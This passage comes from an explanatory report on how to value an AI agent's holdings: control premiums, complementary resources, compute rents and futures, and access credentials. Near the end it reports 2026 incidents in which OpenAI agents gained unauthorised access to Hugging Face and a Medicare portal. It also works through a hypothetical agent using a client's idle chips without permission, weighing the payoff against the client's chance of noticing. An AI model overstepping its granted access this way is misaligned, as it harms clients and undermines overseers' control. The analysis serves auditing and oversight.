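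Dyck and Zingales included only purchases that took the buyer from below 20 percent of the shares to above it. They left out sales in which the law tied the price of the block to the price on the exchange. Other things being equal, a block with more than half the votes fetched an extra 9.6 percent of equity, as one would expect if holding a majority matters. The premium was 5.5 percentage points lower when the company had made no profit in the year of the sale or the year before. They had expected this, reasoning that the owner of a struggling company is more likely to be forced to sell.

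The method measures benefits that the controlling owner doesn't share, such as sending profitable business to another company they own. If a new owner runs the company better, the exchange price rises too, so the premium leaves out that gain. Stronger legal protection for small shareholders, wider newspaper readership and better tax compliance were each associated with lower premiums. *International private benefits of control* (Nguyen and Liu, 2011) looked at sales from 1999 to 2007 and found that premiums had fallen significantly. An auditor therefore has no standard percentage to add to the market price of every large holding.

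In the company with 100 shares, control would be worth $14,000 at the average of 14 percent. A and B would both want C's two shares, and bidding against each other could raise the price of the pair from $2,000 to about $16,000. The last price on the exchange would not have reflected this, because that trade was probably between two people who had no chance of running the company.

### Complements and the power to withhold

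Resources are *complements* when they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. In the extreme case, each is useless without the other. Suppose a bottling press and the only mould that fits it can together fulfil a $10,000 contract, and neither has any other use or any scrap value.

No set of weights can give the right total both for each item alone and for the pair. The press and the mould are each worth nothing alone, so both weights must be zero, but they must also add up to $10,000. An auditor who instead values each item by what its owner would lose without it gets $10,000 for each, which adds up to twice what the pair can earn.

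If different people own the press and the mould, each can stop the other from earning anything. Shapley's method for voting also works for money. The owner who joins second adds $10,000, and each owner joins second in half of the possible orders, so each gets $5,000. A resource that is useless on its own can still earn its owner a lot if the owner can bargain over it.

This power to withhold is central to the theory of the firm in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990), which identifies a firm with the assets its owners control. The paper argues that owning a firm differs from buying its services because an owner who falls out with a worker can dismiss that worker and keep everything else, while an outside customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm, and so loses the worker's colleagues and the machines as well.

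Suppose a manufacturer earns $100,000 a year when a certain engineer works on a custom-built machine. It would earn $80,000 with a replacement engineer and nothing without the machine, which would take a year to replace. If the manufacturer owns the machine, the engineer's cooperation adds $20,000, and an equal split of that gives the engineer $10,000. If the engineer owns the machine, the manufacturer would earn nothing without the engineer's cooperation, so an equal split of the $100,000 gives each of them $50,000. Owning the machine is therefore worth $40,000 a year to either of them, whatever its price.

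Ownership also affects what people are willing to invest. Suppose that spending $3,000 on the mould would raise the bottling contract from $10,000 to $14,000. Someone who owns both the press and the mould would gain the full $4,000, so they would make the improvement. Someone who owns only the mould would have to split the gain with the owner of the press. Their $2,000 share wouldn't cover the cost, so they wouldn't invest. Hart and Moore conclude that assets that are useless apart should have a single owner.

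In this theory, *control* of an asset means holding the *residual* rights to it. *An economist's perspective on the theory of the firm* describes these as the owner's right to use the asset in any way that a contract, custom or the law does not rule out. The example agent has a contract for 5,840 chip-hours, but the chips' owner still decides anything the contract leaves open, which could include whether to renew it.

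### What helps a stuck agent?

An agent's resources can be complements, though they may not usually be. For example, an agent with cash but no compute can't plan. *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (Lyu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested for complementarity in agents that had failed at a programming task. The preregistered prediction was that extra thinking would make information and feedback more useful.

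They started from 194 failed attempts at writing a single function and 126 failed attempts at repairing larger software projects. They froze each attempt and gave a model one more try at fixing it, with some combination of three resources:

- computation: one call in which the model writes a diagnosis and a plan, of up to 2,048 tokens
- information: in the single-function tasks, a written specification of what the code must do
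- feedback: a report from running the faulty code on public tests

Each of the three resources was either present or absent, which makes eight combinations. Each model tried all eight several times from the same starting point. Its score was the fraction of hidden tests that the repaired code passed. Six models attempted the single-function tasks, and four attempted the repairs to larger projects.

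Because Lyu and colleagues observed every combination, they could calculate whether two resources helped each other. The *interaction* between a plan and a test report is

score with both − score with the plan − score with the report + score with neither,

averaged over the cases with and without the third resource. For example, if a plan alone raises the score by 0.10, a report alone by 0.06, and both together by 0.11, the interaction is −0.05. A negative interaction means the resources are *substitutes*, because having one makes the other less useful.

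The prediction failed. Lyu and colleagues calculated 36 interactions on the single-function tasks, one for each combination of three resource pairs, six models and two sets of failures (all failures and only the harder ones). Twenty-one were significantly negative and none was significantly positive. A plan and a test report tended to fix the same failures. The interactions were mostly stronger on the harder failures, so they don't just reflect scores reaching the maximum.

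In the larger projects, two kinds of information did complement each other. Telling a model where the code needed changing was worth about nothing on its own (−0.03 to +0.02), and telling it what the change had to do was worth 0.01 to 0.05, but providing both was worth 0.05 to 0.10. The gain beyond their separate values was positive for all four models and statistically clear for three.

The value of each resource also depended on which model used it. In the single-function tasks, an extra plan raised the score of the weakest model by 0.131 and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by only 0.007. Specifications raised the scores of all six models, by 0.064 to 0.136. Per 1,000 tokens added, a specification raised the score between four and more than twenty times as much as a plan did. That comparison leaves out the cost of obtaining a specification, which may be high, because Lyu and colleagues had theirs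 written with access to the correct solution. When they instead used code retrieved from the larger projects by an automatic search, the benefit disappeared.

When four of the models were asked to choose one resource, three chose feedback at least 95 percent of the time, although it was worth at most 0.033 to any model. On the single-function tasks, these three did significantly worse than if they had picked at random. If an agent chooses this poorly, an outsider could not reliably infer bounds on a shadow price from what it buys or keeps.

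The experiment covers only one revision, and feedback may be worth more to an agent that can keep trying. McFadyen and colleagues found this on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated answers raised scores by 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. Extra attempts and feedback were therefore complements on that test. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and HealthBench, feedback made no significant difference to eventual success. So whether two resources raise or lower each other's value can depend on the task and the number of attempts, and a price list includes neither.

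### Better users and competition

The price of a resource reflects what it is worth to the *marginal buyer*, the one who would drop out if the price rose slightly. An agent that can do more with the resource than that buyer can values it above the price. If the agent can buy any amount, it keeps buying until one more unit is worth only the price to it, and it gains from the earlier units, which were worth more to it than they cost. If it runs out of cash first, or the resource is one of a kind, another unit would still be worth more to it than the price.

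Suppose a bankrupt shop auctions its customer records, and three bidders value them at $4,000, $6,000 and $10,000. The bidding stops just above $6,000, when the $6,000 bidder drops out. The records are worth $10,000 to the winner, but a dollar total would count them as about $6,000.

In 1986 the management scholar Jay Barney asked when a firm can profit in this way. He called the markets where firms buy what they need for their strategies *strategic factor markets*. If every bidder understands what a resource can earn, he argued, they bid its price up until the buyer makes no more than a normal return, even if the strategy succeeds. A firm can do better if it judges the resource's future value more accurately than its rivals, if it is lucky, or if it already has something that makes the resource worth more to it than to anyone else. A firm that overestimates the value will tend to outbid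 the others and lose money.

His argument implies a limit on what a capable agent can gain by being a better user. If a second agent with the same abilities joins the auction and also values the records at $10,000, the price rises to about $10,000 and the winner gains almost nothing from the purchase. This could easily happen with AI agents, because many of them run on the same few models. As the number of capable agents in a market grows, prices move closer to what resources are worth to them, and a dollar total becomes a better guide. The total is most likely to be too low for an agent that is much more capable than the other buyers.

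An agent can also get less out of a resource than the people it competes with. METR (2026) compared agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. METR estimated the human cost of a 1 percent speedup at about $2,500, or 16 hours' work, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. It then let agents spend up to $10,000 each, including chip time, on improving a record from March 2026.

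METR calls the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress the agent's *expenditure horizon*. The agent gives better value than the person only below that budget. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had a horizon of about $3,300. By the end of its run, it had made training about 1.5 percent faster, a speedup that would have cost about $3,750 with people doing the work. Two older models made no real progress.

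Running a good agent twice doesn't solve the problem. METR compares the work to picking apples, where an agent that can reach only the lower branches has nothing left to pick on a second run. The agents in the speedrun mostly adjusted numerical settings, and their gains flattened long before the money ran out.

The figures are rough because they depend on what a 1 percent speedup costs people. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if that cost is $1,000 and rises to $14,400 if it is $10,000. METR also thinks its set-up wasted chip time, since experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost in most runs. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that METR did not test models released after Opus 4.8, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which may waste less of their budgets.

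## What does the price of compute leave out?

Even an accurate hourly rent for chips wouldn't show whether more are available, or whether the example agent's chips can work together. The $3 an hour in the agent's total was also an assumption, and rents in the autumn of 2026 would support figures well above and below it. Chip time still seems easier to price than any of the agent's other holdings except cash, because every H100 does much the same work, many companies rent them out by the hour, and several firms publish a daily price.

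### One chip, several prices

Cloud companies rent out chips on different terms. An *on-demand* customer pays a posted rate, starts at once and can stop at any time. A *reserved* customer commits to months or years, usually at a rate the two sides negotiate in private.

Nebius, an AI cloud company, charged $3.85 an hour for an H100 on demand in September 2026 and announced a rate of $4.50 from 1 October. The news site Asianet Newsable took these figures from a customer notice that users had reposted online. In China, the price-reporting company SMM tracks monthly rents for whole servers. SMM's figures for an H100 server in the Yangtze River Delta, the region around Shanghai, averaged 82,500 yuan in September 2026 and reached 87,000. SMM converts the highest rent to 15.1 yuan per chip-hour, which implies a server of eight chips running for 720 hours a month.

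The table applies these rents to the example agent's 5,840 chip-hours, at an assumed 7 yuan to the dollar.

| Price of H100 time | Per chip-hour | Value of 5,840 chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Yangtze River Delta, average monthly rent, September | $2.05 | $11,949 |
| Yangtze River Delta, highest monthly rent, September | $2.16 | $12,601 |
| Assumed in the agent's total | $3.00 | $17,520 |
| Nebius on demand, September | $3.85 | $22,484 |
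| Nebius on demand, from 1 October | $4.50 | $26,280 |

The highest September value is nearly twice the lowest, partly because the products differ. SMM's customers rent eight chips for at least a month, while a Nebius customer can rent one chip for an afternoon. Location also matters, since an agent may not be allowed to process data near Shanghai if its client keeps that data in Virginia.

The form of delivery can also change the rent. SMM reports that suppliers in east China asked 20,000 yuan a month for servers with Huawei's 910B chip that the customer could move to another site, compared with 15,000 yuan online. A one-year lease on H100 servers cost 87,000 yuan a month, as much as the highest monthly rent, although a longer commitment normally earns a discount.

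Customers may not know that others pay less for the same compute. In CME Group's August 2026 announcement of a new financial product, Carmen Li said that two companies buying identical capacity could pay "wildly different prices" with no way to tell who had the better deal. Li runs Silicon Data, which sells price indices meant to solve this problem, so she has an interest in describing it as serious.

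The right price to use in the agent's total depends on how the agent would replace its chips if it lost them. If it needed one chip the same afternoon, the on-demand rate would apply, but it might pay much less if it could wait and commit to a whole server.

### How an index turns offers into a price

An auditor who uses a published index doesn't have to choose among these rents, because the index's designers have already chosen. CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft that the company's oversight body had not approved, describes one such choice. Every hour, the index would average on-demand offers from 15 providers into a price for one H100 chip, a type of graphics processing unit (GPU). It would exclude the largest cloud platforms and all reserved contracts, and convert offers of several chips into a price per chip.

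Each offer has the same weight, however many hours the provider actually sells, except that no provider can carry more than 25 percent of the total. Suppose one provider lists six offers at $2 and four others list one each at $4. The plain average is $2.80. With the cap, the first provider counts for a quarter, so the index is

0.25 × $2 + 0.75 × $4 = $3.50.

The example agent's hours would be worth $16,352 at the plain average and $20,440 with the cap, based on the same ten offers.

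The draft also drops any provider whose average rate has moved by more than 33 percent since its last accepted figure, and readmits it once its rate is within 30 percent of the median of the remaining providers. This guards against typing errors, but it would also exclude a provider that doubled its rate because it had almost run out of chips, which is when an auditor would most want to know.

Different indices measure different parts of the market. Silicon Data's indices track on-demand rates, according to CME Group's May 2026 announcement. Compute Desk (2026), a company that builds rival indices, uses private deals for large blocks of reserved capacity, and says most compute is traded this way. The two companies' indices could therefore diverge even if both are accurate.

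### Is chip time a commodity?

A *futures contract* sets a price today for a purchase at a later date. Exchanges list these contracts for goods such as wheat and oil, where one unit of a given grade is as good as another. Multiplying every chip-hour by one price to get a dollar total assumes that chip-hours are interchangeable in the same way.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, questioned this assumption in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (August 2026). Its preliminary view was that compute may not yet be standardised, traded in enough volume, or *fungible* (any unit can replace any other). It understood the market to be fragmented, with most prices set in private deals. It also warned that dominant firms may have considerable pricing power, so some customers could pay more than others.

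The CFTC raised these doubts while asking for evidence and did not present them as findings. For each way of buying compute, it asked how much customers buy, how many parties trade and whether anyone publishes the price. It also quoted an estimate by the economist Federico Bandi that the chips installed at the end of 2025 provide services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year, a threefold range.

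The request followed a plan by CME Group, which runs several of the largest US futures exchanges, to list two compute contracts. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets out their terms. One contract is for the H100 and the other is for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip. Each covers 730 chip-hours, or one chip for an average month, so the example agent's 5,840 hours would equal eight H100 contracts. Traders could take positions up to 36 months ahead, so an auditor could also see what price they expected for chip time next year.

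CME planned to start trading on 5 October 2026. The CFTC extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November (정, 2026, *엔비디아 GPU도 원유처럼 선물거래⋯美 당국, 출시 연기*). By late October, the agency had received more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), reports that CME agreed on 4 November to a further 60 days of review, on condition that no other regulated exchange listed a similar contract in the meantime. Trading would then start in 2027 at the earliest. The account relies on unnamed sources quoted in the *Financial Times* and on a letter obtained by The Information, a technology publication.

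Some trading has started elsewhere. On 3 December, Compute Desk announced futures based on its own indices of rents for reserved compute, open only to professional traders on a venue regulated in Cyprus. In the United States, CME's head complained in August that Kalshi, a prediction-market company, already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*).

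A busy futures market would give auditors a better public price, but only for a standard chip-hour. 金融界 notes that rent for the same chip varies with its region, its service terms and the cluster it belongs to. The example agent's compute might be better or worse than the standard.

### When money can't buy chips

*Rationing* occurs when a buyer willing to pay the going price still can't get the goods. SMM describes a possible case from early September 2026, when a customer offered up to 100,000 yuan a month for a three-month rental of H100 servers and found none. At about the same time, the last of a batch of servers went for 85,000 yuan, so the customer had offered up to about 18 percent more than the going rate.

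One agent in that market might have an H100 server for a month, which an auditor counts as 85,000 yuan. Another might have 100,000 yuan in cash and need a server. The second has the higher total, but it would give all its cash for the first agent's server. If it can't find a server, it can't do the work. The buying price is then no longer an upper limit on the shadow price, because the agent's failure to buy doesn't show that it values the server at less than that price.

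The Chinese case is only one failed deal, and SMM calls it the first of its kind in that round of price rises. Other customers got servers for less, so this one may have missed those offers in a market where people trade privately, but SMM blames a lack of available servers. It also reports a customer looking for 16 H100 servers with a budget of 90,000 yuan a month for each, compared with 71,000 yuan for a similar request in July. SMM concludes that prices no longer explain which deals go through.

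Several things can stop the price of compute from rising to the level where everyone willing to pay it can get a chip. US export rules have restricted sales of the H100 to China since 2022, so a Chinese supplier that runs out can't simply order more from Nvidia. Reserved contracts also take chips off the market, and if most capacity is already committed, as Compute Desk's account implies, the on-demand price applies only to what remains. During a shortage, customers with reservations keep their chips and other customers have to look for some, even if they have the cash.

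Nebius raised its H100 rate by 17 percent in response to strong demand. If an increase like this leaves enough chips for everyone still willing to pay, the market price remains a usable replacement cost. SMM's evidence comes only from China, so it doesn't show that customers elsewhere lacked chips.

The proposed CME contracts would protect an agent against higher rents but not against rationing. They settle in cash, meaning that one side pays the other the difference between the agreed price and Silicon Data's index, and nobody delivers a chip. Suppose the example agent needs the same hours again next month and buys eight contracts at $3. If they settle at $4.50, it receives

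5,840 × ($4.50 − $3.00) = $8,760,

which is exactly the rise in its rent if it pays the index rate. If the index stays at $3 because suppliers have sold out without raising their posted rates, the contracts pay nothing and the agent has no chips.

### Eight hours at a time

Idle chip time also can't be stored and sold later, as oil or copper can, 金融界 points out. The CFTC mentions electricity as a commodity with the same problem.

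The example agent's 5,840 chip-hours arrive eight an hour over a month, so it can't use them all at once, as it could 5,840 barrels in a warehouse. If it has a day to finish a job, it can use only 8 × 24 = 192 of them. An agent that rents 243 chips for a single day has 5,832 chip-hours and can use them all within that day. At $3 per chip-hour, the two holdings are worth almost the same, $17,520 and $17,496.

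The speed at which chips can exchange data also matters. Training a large model usually involves splitting the work among many chips, which must combine their results after every step. Suppose eight chips calculate for one second in each step, and then each chip must send 14 gigabytes of results to the others. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Sending the results takes 0.035 seconds if the chips are in one server, with links that carry 400 gigabytes a second, but 140 seconds if they are in eight different cities, with connections that carry 0.1 gigabytes a second.

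| | Eight chips in one server | Eight chips in eight cities |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step | 1.035 seconds | 141 seconds |
| Steps in a 730-hour month | about 2.5 million | about 18,600 |
| Chip-hours | 5,840 | 5,840 |
| Value at $3 an hour | $17,520 | $17,520 |

The connected chips complete about 136 times as many steps. The gap is smaller for training methods that combine results less often, and it disappears if the agent only runs eight separate copies of a program that fits on one chip. The scattered chips might even be better for that, since a power cut in one city would stop only one copy.

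In a well-functioning market, connected chips would cost more, at least for customers who need them. But in SMM's September quotes, neither the number of servers nor the length of the lease had much effect on the rent. CF Benchmarks' draft index would hide any premium for connected chips, because it converts each offer to a price per chip and then averages offers of one chip with offers of several. An auditor who wants to know what the agent could do has to find out how its chips are connected.

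### A total that grows by itself

Rents for AI chips rose sharply during 2026. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using data from the company Ornn, reported that rents had risen since January by 35 percent for the H100, 120 percent for the B200 and 160 percent for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Asianet Newsable relayed these figures in September. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January.

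The H200 figure is hard to reconcile with Nebius's price list. If H200 rents grew by 160 percent and H100 rents by 35 percent, the ratio of H200 to H100 rents rose by a factor of 2.60 / 1.35, or about 1.9. In September, Nebius charged 1.17 times as much for an H200 as for an H100. An H200 would therefore have cost only about 0.6 times as much as an H100 in January, although it is the better chip. Ornn's figures must cover a different set of rents, or some of them are wrong. They are more reliable for the direction of the change than for its size.

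When prices rise this fast, an agent's dollar total can grow without the agent acquiring anything. Nebius's October increase alone would add $3,796 to the value of 5,840 H100-hours. By contrast, if accountants record a chip at cost and write it off in equal steps over six years, its recorded value falls by a sixth of that cost each year, even while its rent rises.

To separate changes in holdings from changes in prices, statisticians value the old and new quantities at the same prices. They can use the old prices, as in the *Laspeyres* index, or the new ones, as in the *Paasche* index. Both are named after German economists of the nineteenth century. If 0 marks the earlier date and 1 the later, and Σ means adding up over all the resources, then

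Laspeyres quantity index = Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀

Paasche quantity index = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀.

Suppose an H100-hour cost $2 in January and a B200-hour cost $3. After the price rises that Andreessen Horowitz reported, they would cost $2.70 and $6.60 in September. Over the same period, an agent swaps some of its H100 time for B200 time. The January prices and the quantities are invented.

| | Held in January | Held in September |
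|---|---|---|
| H100-hours | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| B200-hours | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Value at January prices | $11,000 | $10,000 |
| Value at September prices | $17,400 | $18,600 |

The agent's dollar total at current prices rises from $11,000 to $18,600, or 69 percent. The Laspeyres index is 10,000 / 11,000 = 0.91, so at January prices its compute fell by 9 percent. The Paasche index is 18,600 / 17,400 = 1.07, so at September prices its compute grew by 7 percent. Almost all of the 69 percent comes from higher rents, and whether the agent gained any compute depends on which month's prices are used.

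The two indices disagree because one B200-hour was worth 1.5 H100-hours at January prices and 2.4 at September prices. If a B200 does twice as much of the agent's work as an H100, the agent had the equivalent of 6,000 H100-hours on both dates. Irving Fisher recommended multiplying the two indices and taking the square root. Here that gives 0.99, close to no change, but only because the assumed work ratio of two lies between the two price ratios.

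A chip's relative value to a customer can differ from its relative price. The Chinese customer who wanted 16 H100 servers was willing to take 10 H200 servers instead, so it treated each H200 as equal to 1.6 H100s. On Nebius's October price list, an H200 costs 1.2 times as much as an H100. An auditor using that list would understate how much H200s are worth to a customer with those needs.

Fixed prices, however, hide real changes in what the agent can buy. Suppose the example agent has $20,000 in cash and all 5,840 of its H100-hours both just before and just after Nebius's price increase, and it buys any extra hours from Nebius.

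| | At $3.85 an hour | At $4.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Cash plus chip time, in dollars | $42,484 | $46,280 |
| Extra chip-hours the cash can buy | 5,195 | 4,444 |
| Most chip-hours the agent can have | 11,035 | 10,284 |

After the price of compute rises, the total value of the agent's resources is 9 percent higher at current prices and unchanged at fixed prices, but the most compute the agent can obtain falls by 7 percent. The agent is better off only if it can sell its compute hours at the higher price, or if it would otherwise have had to buy them.

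## What is access worth when its price is low or missing?

The example agent's administrator credential adds $0 to its dollar total because there is no lawful market for administrator credentials to other people's systems. A credential is anything that proves to a computer system that its user is allowed in, such as a password or a digital key. Criminals do sell administrator credentials, so an auditor could use a black-market price instead.

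A credential's cost, price and marginal value could be very different. The client's technician may have created it in two minutes, at a cost of about $1 in wages. A criminal forum might offer it for a few thousand dollars. The systems it opens might hold the records of two million customers. Competition tends to pull these three figures together for chip time, but not for the credential, because the client never issued it for sale and a thief didn't pay to have it issued.

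### What stolen access sells for

*Malware Finances and Operations* (Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley, 2023) collects prices from two criminal marketplaces. Genesis Market sold bundles, each containing everything that malicious software had copied from one infected device, including saved passwords and the data that keeps a browser logged in. Database Market sold logins to single online accounts, such as PayPal and Spotify. *Know Your Cybercriminal* (Campobasso and Allodi, 2023) follows an invitation-only Russian market for similar bundles, which the paper calls user profiles.

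*Initial access brokers* sell access to a whole company's network. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* gives prices that the security company Rapid7 gathered from three forums. Cyberint, another security company, published a typical price range.

| What the buyer gets | Market, dates and sample | Asking price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All logins from one infected device | Genesis Market, April 2019 to May 2022, about 500,000 victims | median $5 | Nurmi and colleagues |
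| Login to one online account | Database Market, November 2021 to June 2022, 599 adverts | median $7 | Nurmi and colleagues |
| One user profile | Russian market, January to June 2021, 11,357 profiles | average $21.32 | Campobasso and Allodi |
| A way into a company's network | three forums, July to December 2024 | average just over $2,700 | Infosecurity Magazine |
| A way into a company's network | broker listings, 2024 | mostly $500 to $3,000 | Cyberint |

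One account cost more than access to a device holding many accounts. The two prices come from different markets, but Nurmi and colleagues see them as part of a supply chain in which someone with access to a victim's device can sell the accounts separately for more.

A profile listed at an asking price may never sell. Of the 11,357 profiles in the Russian sample, only 1,193, or about one in ten, sold within a day of appearing. The chance of a sale fell sharply after the first day and was negligible after the sixth. The profiles that sold had an average price of $25.96, above the average for all offers, partly because buyers preferred North American victims, whose profiles made up 12 percent of the offers and 35 percent of the sales.

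Public offers may also leave out the most valuable access. Brokers posted fewer public listings in early 2026 than a year before, and the security company ZeroFox (2026) judged that this probably reflected a maturing market rather than less activity. If brokers now sell their most valuable access in private, an average of public prices is too low.

### What a login can open

In October 2022, the Australian grocer Woolworths reported that someone had used a "compromised user credential" to enter the systems of its online retailer MyDeal. The intrusion exposed the email addresses, phone numbers and delivery addresses of about 2.2 million customers, according to a list of earlier Australian breaches in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

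The dollar value of this depends on whether we count the thief's proceeds or the cost to MyDeal and its customers. Nurmi and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Stone-Gross and others that found lists of a million email addresses selling for $25 to $50. At those prices, 2.2 million addresses would have sold for $55 to $110. The phone numbers would add something, and prices have surely changed since 2011, but the thief's proceeds could still be tiny compared with the cost to the company and its customers.

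An agent can also gain more than its victim loses. If an agent runs its programs overnight on a company's idle chips, it gains valuable compute, while the company may lose little more than the electricity. To measure an agent's power, an auditor needs to know how much the access adds to what the agent can do, and the victim's loss is a poor estimate of that.

Reported losses are also a selected sample. MyDeal made the news because so many people were affected, while a stolen login to an expired streaming subscription usually goes unreported. In Rapid7's *threat landscape report 2026* (2026), valid accounts without multi-factor login (a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone) accounted for 43.9 percent of the incidents the company worked on in 2025. Working credentials therefore play a part in many serious intrusions, but the figure covers only cases that reached Rapid7 and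 doesn't measure what share of stolen credentials leads to an intrusion.

### Why the price is so far below the value

One advert that Nurmi and colleagues collected offered an account with $9,500 of available credit for $30. To see how both numbers could make sense, write the most a buyer would pay for a login as

p × Y − w − r,

where p is the chance that it works, Y is what it yields if it does, w is the cost of the work involved, and r is the expected cost of legal trouble. Suppose that one such login in ten works, and that trying one takes $500 of skilled work and carries an expected legal cost of $420. Then the login is worth

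0.1 × $9,500 − $500 − $420 = $30.

Only the $9,500 and the $30 come from the advert. The other figures are invented, but they let us ask which parts of the discount would still apply to a capable AI agent.

The value of p is low because of a problem in markets for information that Arrow (1962) identified in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it for free. A seller can't display a password without giving it away, so listings on the Russian market name the victim's country and the websites involved but hide the logins. Arrow suggested that buyers might go by the average value of similar information in the past, which makes a good login as cheap as a bad one.

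Sellers have found partial remedies. *The Cynicism of Modern Cybercrime* (2021) lists adverts for streaming and other subscription accounts with warranties of three months to a year. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (2023), a study of hacking tool prices, attributes the higher prices on one Russian market to its vetting of members.

An agent that already holds a credential can check whether it works by logging in. If it does, p is 1, and the login is worth $9,500 − $500 − $420 = $8,580 to the agent, or 286 times its price. The example agent uses its credential to maintain a client's software, so it already knows that the credential works, and a price discounted because nine in ten logins don't work would be far too low.

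An agent's skill affects w. Arrow noted that the owner of information may be less able to exploit it than others, which helps to explain why thieves sell logins instead of using them. If an agent can do the $500 of work with $20 of compute, even an untested login is worth $510 to it. This advantage shrinks once equally capable agents start bidding, as it does with any resource that a better user can buy cheaply.

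The effect on r is less clear. Nobody can send an agent to prison, although its operator might face a lawsuit or prosecution and would probably shut the agent down. An agent with nothing else to lose could treat the risk as small. But if the example agent would lose its other $57,520 of resources if discovered, a 1 percent chance of discovery is an expected loss of about $575, more than the $420 assumed for a human criminal.

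However capable an agent is, a system's owner can still cancel a stolen login, but a fast agent may be able to use it first. Suppose owners cancel a fifth of the remaining stolen logins each day. After five days only 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, still work, so an agent that finishes in an hour avoids most of the risk that a slower person would face. Speed doesn't help when the use itself takes a long time, such as tracking a competitor's orders for a year.

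Copying is another problem that a more capable agent can't solve. Arrow observed that any buyer can break the seller's monopoly on information by reproducing it at little or no cost. The Russian market removes a profile after one sale, but the thief could still keep a copy. Nurmi and colleagues found the same victims' data both for sale on Genesis Market and in collections that criminals had posted for free. They suggest that the criminals may have been advertising or covering their tracks, or that a rival leaked the data. An agent usually can't tell who else has its login, and if two holders go after the same $9,500, the slower one may get nothing.

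Multiplying quantity by price is also misleading when access can be copied. Two chip-hours do twice as much work as one, but a thousand copies of a password give an agent no more access than one copy, so at $5 a copy it could add almost $5,000 to its total without being able to reach anything new. An auditor would do better to list the systems an agent can reach and count each system once.

### Access that nobody bought

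In two cases in 2026, AI agents gained access without buying it, so a dollar total would have no purchase to count. In July, agents running OpenAI's models in an internal security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents used credentials already exposed on the public internet.

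In the other case, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Cyprus Mail reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the company's notice, which describes access "without a private account or password". A complete list of the agent's credentials would therefore not have shown this access.

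### Permissions and spending limits

Most access that people give agents is lawful. A user who connects an agent to a mailbox or a company card usually charges nothing for the permission, and the agent normally has no right to sell or transfer it.

The nearest thing to a market price for sending email is the price of spam. Stone-Gross et al. (2011) found that criminals charged $100 to $500 per million messages. At that rate, one message to each of a firm's 40 clients is worth between 0.4 and 2 cents. But this price covers only delivery to an inbox. It leaves out the authority to act for the firm, which lets a message from the firm's own address place an order or accept a contract.

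Permission to spend money comes with a figure in dollars, the spending limit, which an auditor might mistake for a price. Suppose a company lets an agent spend up to $5,000 a day from an account that holds $20,000 and receives another $3,000 every morning. Over t days, the agent can spend at most the smaller of

5,000 × t and 20,000 + 3,000 × t.

The first expression is what the limit allows, and the second is what the account contains. The table also shows what would happen if the company doubled the limit.

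| Days until the company withdraws permission | Most the agent can spend, limit $5,000 a day | Most the agent can spend, limit $10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 7 | $35,000 | $41,000 |
| 30 | $110,000 | $110,000 |

The same $5,000 limit can therefore let the agent spend $5,000 or $110,000, depending mainly on how soon someone intervenes. Doubling the limit doubles what the agent can spend in a day but adds nothing over a month. When there is a limit, the agent's dollar total should include only what it could spend before someone stopped it.

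Even that may overstate what the access is worth if the company restricts what the agent can buy. If the card works only at suppliers of spare parts, the agent can't use it to rent chips for compute, and any parts the agent buys belong to the company.

### An estimate for the example agent

We can estimate the value of the administrator credential by multiplying the agent's chance of success if it tried to use the credential by what that use would yield. We leave out the chance that this particular agent would want to try, because the total is supposed to measure what a capable agent could do, whatever its goals. All the figures that follow are assumptions.

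Start with the authorised use. The client pays $2,000 a month for maintenance, into an account the agent can spend from, and the work takes $500 of compute. Each month of use therefore yields $1,500. The contract has six months left, and at the start of each month there is a 5 percent chance that the client cancels it for good. The expected number of paid months is

0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁶ ≈ 5.03,

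so the credential is worth about $7,550.

The credential also gives control of 16 H100 chips that the client leaves idle for ten hours a night. If the agent would otherwise rent chips at $3 an hour each, using these without permission is worth 16 × 10 × $3 = $480 a night. If there is a 20 percent chance after each night that the client notices and cancels the credential, the agent gets five nights on average, worth $2,400 in total.

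The auditor shouldn't add the $2,400 from unauthorised use to the $7,550 from authorised use, because a client that caught the agent would also end the maintenance contract. On these assumptions the authorised use is worth more, so the credential's value is $7,550. If the chance of discovery were only 2 percent a night, the agent would get 50 nights on average, worth $24,000, and the unauthorised use would be worth more.

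The agent's dollar total of $57,520 would rise to $65,070 with the first estimate and to at least $81,520 with the second. Using the average forum price of $2,700 instead would bring the total to $60,220. An outsider would find it hard to choose between the two estimates because they differ only in how closely the client watches its chips at night.

An expected value can also make a dangerous credential look harmless. If this one carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of moving $2 million out of the client's bank account, that possibility would add at most $2,000 to the estimate, the same as a guaranteed payment of $2,000.

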